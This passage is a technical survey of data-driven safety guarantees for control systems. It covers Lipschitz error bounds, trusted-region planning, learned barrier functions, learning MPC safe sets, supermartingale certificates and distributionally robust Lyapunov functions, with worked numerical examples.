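Two systems can produce the same recorded transitions and still behave differently a millimetre away, as in the maze with the thin wall. Any certificate for unrecorded points therefore needs an assumption that relates them to recorded ones. One common assumption limits how fast the dynamics, or a model's errors, can change between neighbouring points. Another is that if recorded actions once took the system from a state to its goal, the same actions will do so again.

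### The error between data points

Let f̂ be a learned model of the dynamics f, and let e(s, a) = f(s, a) − f̂(s, a) be its error. At a recorded pair (s̄, ā) the designer can compute this error, because the dataset contains the true next state. If L is the Lipschitz constant of e, the most that the error can change per unit distance, the triangle inequality gives

‖e(s, a)‖ ≤ ‖e(s̄, ā)‖ + L‖(s, a) − (s̄, ā)‖.

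Suppose the error at the nearest data point is 0.01, L is 2 and the designer can tolerate an error of 0.05. That point can then be at most (0.05 − 0.01)/2 = 0.02 away.

A grid that guarantees this throughout a unit cube needs 25 points along each axis if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. That is 25³ = 15,625 points in three dimensions and 25¹⁵, or about 10²¹, in fifteen. With straight-line distance, the corners of each grid cell are further from its centre, so the grid needs 85,184 points in three dimensions and about 6 × 10²⁹ in fifteen. The hopper task has fifteen state and action variables, and its 8.5 million transitions would not fill a grid with three points per axis.

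The usual reply is that the data need not cover the whole cube. Records of purposeful behaviour tend to lie near a set of much lower dimension. For example, a walking robot's joints move together. If three quantities determine the other twelve, the number of points needed depends on three dimensions instead of fifteen. But the certificate then holds only within 0.02 of that set, so the controller has to keep the system within that distance.

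### A trusted region and a plan that stays inside

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, turn the error bound into a planning method. Their trusted region D contains every state-action pair within a distance r of some training pair, after they discard training pairs with unusually large errors. If e_T is the largest remaining training error and b is the furthest that any pair in D lies from a training pair, the model's error in D is at most

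ε = Lb + e_T.

A predicted state can be wrong by up to ε, so the planner keeps to pairs at least ε inside D. This is easy to check if L is below 1 and r exceeds e_T/(1 − L). Since b is at most r, ε is then smaller than r, and any pair within r − ε of a single training pair qualifies. With L = 0.5, e_T = 0.01 and r = 0.04, ε is at most 0.03 and the planner can use pairs within 0.01 of a training pair. With L = 2 this test never works, because the error bound at the edge of a ball exceeds the ball's radius. The test therefore works only if the model's error varies slowly. In the experiments, the estimates of L were between 0.09 and 0.22.

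The planner searches for a complete path to the goal before the robot moves, so it finds dead ends in the model rather than during execution. It also checks that the robot can hold its position at the goal. The planner therefore needs to find only one path that ends where the system can stay, instead of a control-invariant set.

Small errors could still accumulate along the path. To prevent this, the controller observes the real state s̃_t at each step and solves

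f̂(s̃_t, ã_t) = s_{t+1}

for the action ã_t that should bring the system exactly back to the plan. The real next state is then within ε of the planned one, and the same argument applies at the next step. Solving this equation for any small error requires at least as many action variables as state variables. A robot arm with velocity control qualifies. The braking car, with two state variables and one action, does not, and neither does the hopper.

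The corrections also use up some of the available action. In the system s' = 2s + a, cancelling a state error of 0.03 changes the action by 0.06, so the plan must leave that much of the action range unused. Knuth and colleagues check for this, but they don't account for another effect of the correction in their proof. The executed state and action can differ from the planned ones by 0.03 and 0.06, a distance of 0.067, while the planner only ensures a margin of 0.03. The executed pair may therefore fall outside D, where the error bound does not hold, though a wider margin would repair the proof.

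The table gives the largest tracking errors in runs without obstacles. The ordinary planner also used a learned model but ignored the trusted region and the feedback conditions.

| System | State and action variables | Training points | Guaranteed bound ε | Worst error | Worst error, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test system | 4 | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 9 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
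| Robot arm | 14 | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The arm result supports the reply about low-dimensional data. The training points came from expert trajectories and small perturbations of them. 2,475 of these points were enough for a bound in 14 dimensions because the region covers only a narrow tube around the demonstrations.

Feedback mattered as much as staying inside the trusted region. On the two-variable system, plans inside the region ended an average of 0.04 from the goal with feedback corrections and 12.4 without them. A learner that has seen only an expert's actions may be unable to make such corrections. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if a system may be unstable without feedback, imitation errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the expert keeps the system stable. The result does not restrict the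 learned policy, but it requires a state dimension that grows with the logarithm of the run length.

### Estimating the constant

The bound holds only if L is large enough, and L depends on the unknown dynamics. Knuth and colleagues estimate it from the steepest slopes they can find:

1. They draw a batch of pairs of sample points, and record the largest change in the error per unit distance.
2. They repeat this for many batches.
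3. They fit a distribution with a finite upper end to the recorded maxima.
4. They take the estimated upper end, plus a statistical margin, as the value of L.

The margin is meant to make each estimate high enough with probability 97.5%. The method needs three such constants, one for the error and two for the model, so the intended probability that all three estimates are high enough is 0.975³, or about 93%. If they are, the guarantee holds for a run of any length.

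That probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. With finite samples, the estimate can miss a small patch where the error changes sharply. The arm experiment in the table used 275 samples for the estimate. If such a patch covered a thousandth of the region, 275 independent samples would all miss it with probability 76%. Testing how well the distribution fits the observed maxima can't reveal a patch that no sample hit.

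This limitation is not specific to one estimator. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that data cannot provide an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant unless they include every point, because the constant is the steepest slope anywhere. What data can provide is a lower confidence bound. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) considers the worst case, where the slope reaches its maximum at a single point. Two samples must then fall close to that point, on opposite sides of it and along the steepest direction. The paper bounds the probability of failure by

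3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where n is the number of samples, d the dimension, δ the tolerance and κ a constant that depends on d. Halving the tolerance at the same bound takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many samples in three dimensions, and about 540 million times as many in fifteen.

If the estimate is too low, the certificate is wrong, with no visible sign of the problem. If the true constant in the first example is 2 and the estimate is 1, the designer accepts points up to 0.04 from the data, where the error can reach 0.09, almost twice the tolerance. In the method of Knuth and colleagues, the margin ε would also be too small, so the system could leave the trusted region while following a plan that passed every check.

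The estimate is even harder to make from a fixed dataset. Knuth and colleagues need independent samples from the region, but successive records of a trajectory are not independent. For the arm, they could query a simulator at perturbed states and actions, which an offline learner cannot do.

### How densely demonstrations must cover a safe set

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, apply the same reasoning to barrier functions. They assume known dynamics and safe demonstrations, and fit a function h that should be non-negative on the safe set. Let D be the union of balls of radius ε around the demonstrated states. A thin layer around D counts as unsafe, much as unfamiliar states do for the in-distribution barrier function. Castañeda and colleagues encouraged the barrier condition at sampled points without claiming that it held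 between them. Robey and colleagues close that gap by requiring margins at the samples:

- In the layer, h ≤ −γ_u at sampled points, and every point of the layer has a sample closer than γ_u/L_h. Then h is negative throughout the layer.
- At demonstrated states far enough inside D, h ≥ γ_s, with ε ≤ γ_s/L_h. Then h is non-negative throughout the balls around them.
- At every demonstrated state, the expert's action gives dh/dt + α(h) ≥ γ_d, with ε ≤ γ_d/L_q. Then the same action satisfies the barrier condition at every state within ε.

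Here L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, and L_q is that of dh/dt + α(h) for a fixed action. If all three conditions hold, h is a valid barrier function on D. The third condition ensures that, at an unrecorded state, the action from a nearby demonstration also satisfies the barrier inequality.

The requirements are demanding even in two dimensions. In a planar example, Robey and colleagues use ε = 0.0167 and γ_d = 0.01, so L_q may be at most 0.6. Their demonstrations cover a ring with inner radius 0.13 and outer radius 0.47, which requires at least 720 discs of radius ε. The certified ring, with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, has just over half that area because h must fall from γ_s to −γ_u without becoming too steep.

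The number of samples needed to cover a set of diameter r in d dimensions is proportional to (r/ε)^d. Robey and colleagues reply that demonstrations shrink the region that needs covering. This reduces r but not necessarily d. Halving r in fifteen dimensions divides the number of samples by about 33,000, which would bring 10²¹ down to about 3 × 10¹⁶.

Known dynamics help because the constants then belong to functions the designer can inspect. If h is a neural network, the product of the norms of its weight matrices is a loose upper bound on L_h. L_q also involves the gradient of h, and Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for a network's gradient other than sampling. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extend the conditions to dynamics and measurement models with bounded errors, and test them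 on camera images from a driving simulator.

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) builds the barrier function and the safe set without a model, using single transitions with several actions tried at each sampled state. It assumes a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. The drawback is that the dynamics usually change faster from state to state than a good model's error does. For example, if s' = 2s + a, a transition recorded from a state 0.02 away under the same action locates the next state only to within 0.04.

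*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reduces the number of samples needed for certification by dividing the set into segments with different density requirements, but the number still grows exponentially with the state dimension. Certification is also easier if the guarantee covers fewer steps. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes, for unknown systems, certificates whose value may rise by up to c per step. If the value starts at or below η and is at least γ in every unsafe state, the system is safe for T steps as long as η + cT < γ. With η = 0, γ = 1 and c = 0.01, the certificate guarantees safety for 99 steps.

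### The sampled safe set

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, rely on replay instead. Their controller repeats a task, such as a lap of a race track, from the same starting state and is designed to improve with each attempt. The goal is an equilibrium, where the system stays put without any input. The sampled safe set contains every state visited in a successful run. Replaying the inputs recorded from any of these states onward finishes the task without violating a constraint.

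The controller plans N steps ahead with a model and requires the last planned state to be in the sampled safe set. It chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, counting the cheapest recorded way to finish from that last state. The proof that it always finds a plan is short:

1. At the start of a new run, the first N steps of an earlier successful run form an acceptable plan.
2. Suppose the controller has an acceptable plan at time t, ending in a recorded state z. It executes the first action.
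3. Because the model is exact, the system arrives at the second state of the plan.
4. The rest of the plan followed by the input recorded at z is again N steps long. It ends in the state that followed z in the recording, which is also in the set.
5. By induction, the controller never runs out of acceptable plans.

The set is control-invariant for the same reason a coherent dataset is. Every recorded state has a recorded continuation, and each recording leads to a place where the system may stay. Recordings that stop early do not affect this because they do not count as successes.

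Rosolia and Borrelli also prove that the cost never rises from one run to the next. In a simulated task where a car drives round an obstacle, a crude first run took 39 steps, and the next runs took 21, 18, 17 and 16. Later runs use data from the earlier ones, so only the drop from 39 to 21 is possible with the original recording alone.

The guarantee ensures that the system could return to a recorded state within N steps, but it may not keep the system near the data, because the controller replans at every step and may keep postponing the return. This does no harm with an exact model, but a learned model would have to make predictions in the gaps between recordings, where it has the least data.

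Replay also requires dynamics that repeat exactly. In s' = 2s + a, the inputs −1, −1, −1 and −0.4 take the system from 0.9 through 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 to 0, and zero input keeps it there. If the system starts at 0.901 and replays the same inputs, the deviation doubles at every step and reaches 1.024 after ten steps. If actions must lie between −1 and 1, no later action can bring the system back. Rosolia and Borrelli acknowledge that disturbances void all the guarantees.

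### From recorded points to a continuous set

Planning to hit one of many isolated points is also slow to compute. Rosolia and Borrelli's follow-up, *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (2017), describes an exact remedy for linear systems. If the limits on states and inputs are convex, the set of weighted averages of recorded successful states is also control-invariant. Starting from an average of recorded states, applying the same weighted average of their recorded inputs finishes the task. In the example above, 0.45 is halfway between 0.9 and 0. Halving the inputs recorded from 0.9 gives −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.2, which take the system from 0.45 through 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.

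Linearity thus makes it possible to certify infinitely many unrecorded states without a Lipschitz constant. The guarantee generally fails for nonlinear systems. It also fails when there is an obstacle, because the average of one recorded run that passes it on the left and another that passes it on the right may go straight through it.

Later work on linear systems allows for disturbances. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) builds the set from all the states the controlled system can reach under the possible disturbances. Recorded runs can only approximate this set, because each run shows the effect of one sequence of disturbances. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) also allows for uncertain parameters and builds its invariant set from earlier predicted trajectories instead of recorded ones.

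### LS3

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to robots that see only camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state of 32 numbers, and a learned model predicts how this state changes. A classifier replaces the list of recorded states and estimates the probability that a latent state belongs to the sampled safe set. The planner requires the last state of its plan to have a high probability of being in that set, and every state to have a low probability of violating a constraint.

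States in failed runs pose a problem for the classifier, because a run can pass through a safe state and fail later. Wilcox and colleagues therefore train it towards

max{1_S(s_t), γ_S C(s_{t+1})},

where 1_S is 1 for states from successful runs and 0 otherwise, C is the classifier's own output and γ_S is a discount. A state thus gets credit if the next state looks safe. The LDM backup spreads danger backwards from bad states, whereas this update spreads safety backwards from good ones. An overestimate of safety at one state therefore makes earlier states look safer too.

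Each replacement removes a premise of the feasibility proof. The system may not go where the learned model predicts, and the classifier may accept a latent state from which no recorded trajectory continues. LS3 also adjusts the classifier's threshold while it runs. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge that these continuous approximations lose the theoretical guarantees.

They tested LS3 in three simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. Training started from an offline dataset that included demonstrations and constraint violations, and then continued with new trials. The rates below cover all the training runs:

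| Task | Success | Success without the safe set | Violations | Violations without the safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving round an obstacle | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% |
| Pushing three blocks | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% |

The learned set clearly helped the robot finish the task, most with the blocks. It also cut violations by more than half in the first two tasks, but only slightly with the blocks. About one run in ten still violated a constraint in the two harder tasks. With the blocks, a reinforcement learning method without a safe set violated constraints in only 3.3% of runs, but it succeeded in only 42.5%. Wilcox and colleagues attribute its low violation rate to spending less time near the places where violations occur.

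### Recent work on learned safe sets

Newer methods make similar trade-offs. *Reference-Free Iterative Learning Model Predictive Control with Neural Certificates* (2025) requires plans to end in a sub-level set of a learned certificate instead of at the recorded states. This gives the planner a continuous target, but the certificate then has to be correct at unrecorded states. *SIT-LMPC* (Zang, Amine and colleagues, including Rosolia, 2026) extends learning MPC to nonlinear systems with random disturbances. It handles safety with an adaptive penalty and reports that the system satisfied its constraints in simulations and on hardware.

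*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) compares several ways of using learned safe sets to control a robot arm. None of the methods accounts directly for modelling errors, so the experiments add hand-tuned margins to the joint limits and obstacle sizes. When the model was wrong, the methods with safe sets failed less often than a planner without a safe set, except for one method that was overcautious. The paper notes that its error levels are illustrative and do not fully describe the model's uncertainty.

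Replay can also use a Lipschitz assumption, so that a stored run provides information about nearby states. *Data-Driven MPC with Adaptively Sampled Non-Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses costs from imperfect demonstrations to bound the cost of its policy at new states, assuming that the optimal cost has a Lipschitz constant L_J. If the optimal cost from a state is 10 and L_J is 20, the optimal cost from any state within 0.1 of it is at most 12.

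*Data-driven Acceleration of MPC with Guarantees* (2025) derives a density condition for a policy based on stored MPC solutions. Every state x must have a stored state x_i with

‖x − x_i‖ ≤ β(J_i + η)/((2 + β)λ),

where J_i is the remaining cost from x_i, β sets the looseness of the performance guarantee, η is a small positive number and λ is a constant that extends the stored costs to neighbouring states. With β = 0.5 and λ = 10, a stored state with a remaining cost of 10 covers a radius of 0.2, while one with a remaining cost of 1 covers only 0.02. The data can thus be sparse far from the goal but must become dense close to it. The guarantee also assumes that the policy can always continue without violating a constraint. A sufficient value for λ depends on upper bounds for the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the cost, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation.

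## Random dynamics, hidden state and changed conditions

Like replay, the theorems for the exact LDM and for state-constrained Q-learning (SCQL) assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In practice, outcomes can vary by chance, sensors can miss part of the state, and the system can change after the recordings end.

### A small risk at every step

Suppose that at each step, from every state in an invariant set, a gust or a slip takes the system out of the set with probability p. The probability of staying in the set for T steps is then (1 − p)^T.

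| Chance of leaving per step | Stays 100 steps | Stays 1,000 steps | Stays 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.005% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

A controller with a 99.9% chance of staying within the data at each step has a 37% chance of staying there for 1,000 steps. For a 95% chance, the risk of leaving at each step has to fall to about 0.005%. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 60,000 independent transitions under that controller with no exits.

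If a system has at least a fixed positive probability p of leaving a set at each step, it will eventually leave with probability 1, however small p is. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a controller with limited actions can't keep a system with such noise in a bounded set forever. *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, by Steinhardt and Tedrake, therefore bounds the probability of leaving a region within a given time.

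### Supermartingale certificates

Their bound uses a non-negative function W of the state that is at least λ everywhere outside the region. Inside the region, W may rise by at most β per step on average:

E[W(s')] ≤ W(s) + β.

If W starts at W₀, then the probability of leaving within T steps is at most

(W₀ + βT)/λ.

The proof is short:

1. Imagine that the system freezes at the moment it leaves the region. Its average W after T steps is then at most W₀ + βT.
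2. A non-negative quantity with average m is at least λ with probability at most m/λ (Markov's inequality).
3. Every run that has left the region is frozen at a state with W ≥ λ, so the same limit applies to the probability of leaving.

When β is zero, the values of W along a run form a supermartingale, a random process that never rises on average. Steinhardt and Tedrake point out that no such W exists for smooth dynamics if the noise persists at the resting point, because W is zero there and any disturbance raises it on average. They credit Kushner with similar bounds that allow W to rise slowly on average.

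The choice of W strongly affects the bound. For example, in the system s' = 2s + a + w, w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 and a lies between −1 and 1. While |s| is below 0.5, the action a = −2s cancels the state and leaves only the noise. With W = s², β is 0.01 and λ is 0.25, so for a start at zero the bound reaches 100% after 25 steps. With W = exp(47.5s²) − 1, β is about 3.5 and λ is about 144,000, so the bound after 1,000 steps is 2.4%, compared with a true probability of 0.06%.

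Steinhardt and Tedrake search for certificates of this exponential shape. Their method requires polynomial dynamics and Gaussian noise, and uses sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They report solving a problem with ten state variables, while a grid-based method reached its limit at five to eight. In one example, they bound the probability that a pendulum balanced upright tips more than 30 degrees within an hour, or 360,000 steps. Staying within 30 degrees for the full hour with 95% probability requires an average risk per step of about one in seven million.

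Neural networks remove the restriction to polynomials. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) trains a policy and a supermartingale certificate together for general nonlinear systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) addresses the case where the designer does not know the noise distribution.

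To keep a system near its data, a designer would need a W that is at least λ wherever the chosen action has density below c.

### How averaging hides a trap

A learned LDM responds to randomness by averaging. Suppose that "right" at s0 in the earlier three-state example slips to s1 one time in ten. A normal transition gives the training target max{1.61, 1.39} = 1.61, and a slip gives max{1.61, 4.61} = 4.61. Algorithm 1 minimises the squared error, and the value that does so is the mean of the targets:

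0.9 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 1.91.

This is below the threshold of 2.30 for c = 0.1, so the action passes, even though one attempt in ten leaves the system stuck at s1 forever. It would still pass if the slip happened 23% of the time. Going back from s2 now also has the value 1.91, so the constraint allows the controller to move back and forth between s0 and s2. After seven trips, the system is more likely than not to be stuck.

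The result also depends on how rare the trap is in the data. If staying at s1 had probability 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the average would be 2.37 and the action would fail, although both probabilities are far below c.

The averaged value gives only a weak guarantee. If the averages are exact and no value is negative, G never rises on average when the controller keeps choosing the action with the lowest G. G is therefore a supermartingale, and the probability that the density ever falls to c or below is at most G/(−log c). This bound is 1.91/2.30, or 83%, for "right", and 100% for an action that only just passes the threshold. A bound of 5% would require a G of at most 0.115, which is possible only if the current state-action pair has a probability of at least 0.89.

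Using the worst outcome instead of the average is too strict. The value of "right" becomes 4.61, so no action at s0 passes. With Gaussian noise and bounded data, no action would pass anywhere.

A certificate that measures probability directly does better. Set W to 0 at s2, 0.1 at s0 and 1 at s1, and let the controller go right once and then stay. W does not rise on average, so with λ = 1 the bound is 10% over any number of steps. This equals the true risk, so the user can decide whether it is acceptable.

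Randomness affects SCQL differently, because SCQL assumes the controller can choose the next state. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 one time in a hundred and to a state worth 0 otherwise. If the dataset contains a transition to the valuable state, SCQL counts that state as reachable in one step. Ignoring the discount, it then values the move at 10, as if it always succeeded, instead of at its expected value of 0.1.

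### What the sensors miss

An outcome can also look random because the controller observes only part of the state. Suppose a camera shows a car's distance to a wall but not its speed. At 10 m, the car looks the same whether it is moving at 8 m/s and can stop in time or at 12 m/s and can't.

Kang and colleagues address this case in an appendix. Let h(s) be the observation o in state s. They define an averaged system on observations,

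f_obs(o, a) = the mean of h(f(s, a)) over the states s that could have produced o,

and apply the LDM to it. The data do not reveal f_obs, so the algorithm instead averages the backup's values over the next observations recorded after (o, a). Proposition E.1 then gives an error bound of the same form as Proposition 8.2, including the problematic factor R. It adds one term to the fitting error: the average difference between a backup that uses f_obs and one that averages over recorded observations.

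The guarantee therefore concerns expected observations, which may be impossible. Suppose a drone approaches a pillar at position 0, and wind that its camera can't detect pushes it to −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both positions are safe and familiar, each with a value of 1.5. The average position is 0, inside the pillar, where nothing was recorded and the value is 10. The backup through f_obs gives 10, which rules out the manoeuvre, while averaging the values of the recorded observations gives 1.5, which permits it.

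The extra error term is thus 8.5 for this manoeuvre, and more data can't reduce it. Kang and colleagues state that, if a second derivative is bounded by M, the error shrinks in proportion to

√(M²σ_obs/|D|),

where σ_obs is the largest variance of the next observation and |D| is the size of the dataset. The example contradicts this. Let the value at position o be 10 − 8.5o², which has a second derivative of constant size 17. The variance is 1, and the difference is 8.5 with a hundred transitions or a hundred million. In general, the mean of a function can differ from its value at the mean by up to Mσ_obs/2, which doesn't depend on the amount of data. The stated rate would make sense if the algorithm averaged the observations first and then evaluated G, but in that case it would forbid the safe manoeuvre.

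The opposite case, where the averaged system looks safer than the real one, is more dangerous. Suppose a car's damaged steering throws it into the left or right ditch with equal probability, and nearly all the data come from the middle of the road. The average of the two ditches is the middle of the road, so the averaged system appears to stay close to the data while the real car always ends up in a ditch. Averaging over recorded observations again gives the better answer, because it assigns a high value to both ditches. The algorithm can therefore behave better than the averaged system that its guarantee describes.

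For some problems f_obs doesn't exist at all. In the three-state example, for instance, no state is the average of s1 and s2.

The extra term vanishes when the observation reveals the full state. Kang and colleagues note that adding past observations narrows the range of possible states. For example, two successive images of the wall show the car's speed. Past images help less with a hidden condition, such as a patch of ice ahead, that has not yet affected anything in view.

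### A heavier load

A change in the system itself is harder to notice, because every state and action can still look familiar. Suppose the braking car from the first section carries a load that reduces its braking from 5 to 4 m/s². At 10 m from the wall, its highest safe speed is now 8.9 m/s instead of 10. If it approaches at 9.5 m/s, it still satisfies the old certificate v² ≤ 10d, but even with full braking it hits the wall at 3.2 m/s.

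The old certificate first fails 5.1 m from the wall, almost 5 m after the collision became unavoidable. Until then, the unloaded car could stop from each position and speed, and full braking is an ordinary action in the recorded data. An LDM fitted to the old data would give no warning either, because neither of its inputs includes the load.

The change does show in the transitions. After a tenth of a second of full braking, the car has slowed by 0.4 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s. A monitor that compares predicted with observed next states, like that of Cao and Bansal, could detect this difference, but only once the car brakes. If it first brakes at 10 m, the warning comes too late. A brake test further from the wall would reveal the problem in time.

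A designer who knows the load limit can instead build the certificate for that limit. With v² ≤ 8d the car is safe loaded or empty, but it has to approach more slowly even when it is empty.

### Distributionally robust Lyapunov functions

Distributionally robust control is an alternative when the designer has only samples of the uncertain quantity. Gramlich, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally robust LMI synthesis for LTI systems*, describe it as optimising against the worst probability distribution in an ambiguity set, whereas classical robust control considers the worst single disturbance. The ambiguity set contains all distributions close to the samples, usually as measured by Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

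Long, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Lyapunov Function Search Under Uncertainty*, use this idea to find Lyapunov functions from a finite set of disturbance samples, even if the disturbances at run time follow a different distribution. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy and Lyapunov-Certificate Learning*, train the controller as well. Their system is

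dx/dt = f(x, u) + Φ(x, u)ξ,

where u is the action and ξ contains unknown parameters such as mass and friction. They know f and Φ and have N samples ξ₁, …, ξ_N. The Lyapunov function V should fall at a rate of at least η‖x‖ with probability at least 1 − ε, under every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the samples. For ε ≤ 1/N, a sufficient condition at every x other than the goal is

(r/ε)‖Φᵀ∇V‖ + max over i of dV/dt(x, ξ_i) + η‖x‖ ≤ 0.

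V must therefore fall for the worst sample, with a margin to spare that depends on how strongly ξ affects V.

A one-variable system shows what the margin does. Let dx/dt = ξx + u with the controller u = −kx, and take V = |x|. The condition becomes

k ≥ max ξ_i + r/ε + η.

If the largest of ten samples is 2, and r = 0.05, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.1, the controller needs k ≥ 2.6. The margin r/ε is 0.5 because a distribution within distance 0.05 of the samples can have at most a tenth of its probability more than 0.5 away from every sample.

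The proof that this stabilises the whole system skips a step. Long and colleagues show that at each state the condition holds for most values of ξ, then treat this as if most values of ξ satisfied it at all states. Suppose there are ten equally likely loads, and each makes V rise in a different region. At every state V falls for at least nine of the ten, but no load makes V fall everywhere. The sufficient condition closes this gap because, if it holds at every state, any ξ within r/ε of some sample makes V fall everywhere, and such values have probability at least 1 − ε.

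They choose r with a formula that ensures the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. The radius shrinks as 1/√N for one or two unknown parameters, and as N^(−1/k) for k > 2 parameters (k here is not the gain above). With five parameters, halving the radius takes 32 times as many samples. More samples also make the condition harder to satisfy, because ε may be at most 1/N. For a single parameter, going from 10 to 100 samples divides r by about 3, but ε has to fall from 0.1 to 0.01, so the margin r/ε roughly triples. In return, the guarantee covers 99% of cases instead of 90%.

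The other assumptions limit how far this helps with a changed payload:

- The parameters stay fixed during a run, so the theorem doesn't cover a load that shifts on the way.
- The uncertain term is zero at the goal. A robot arm that holds an unknown weight out to one side violates this, because the weight changes the action needed to keep the arm still.
- The samples must show how ξ varies. If every recording used the same payload, the samples are all alike, and the designer has to guess the radius.
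- For neural networks, training must satisfy the condition at enough sampled states for Lipschitz constants to extend it to the rest. The guarantee is then convergence to a small ball around the goal.

Long and colleagues report that in two simulated control problems their controllers remained stable with parameters outside the sampled distribution. V certifies stability but does not account for data density. However, if the states in a sub-level set of V, paired with the controller's actions there, all lie in the in-distribution set, the system stays near the data for every ξ that the condition covers.

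Newer work relaxes the requirement for an accurate model. *L1-DRAC* (2025) notes that the distributionally robust methods it reviews usually assume accurate dynamics and place all the uncertainty in the disturbance. Its adaptive controller handles uncertain nonlinear dynamics with random noise, and guarantees in advance a bound on how far the state distribution can stray from that of the nominal model. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (Hakobyan, Nazarians and colleagues, 2026) passes such bounds to an MPC planner, which gives the planner a certified ambiguity set for the robot's own state without samples, though it still uses samples for uncertainty in the environment. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) introduces a safety filter with probabilistic certificates that allow for an uncertain distribution.

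An adaptive controller can respond to a load that isn't in any recording because it reacts to how the system actually moves, but it can't make the loaded car's brakes stronger.
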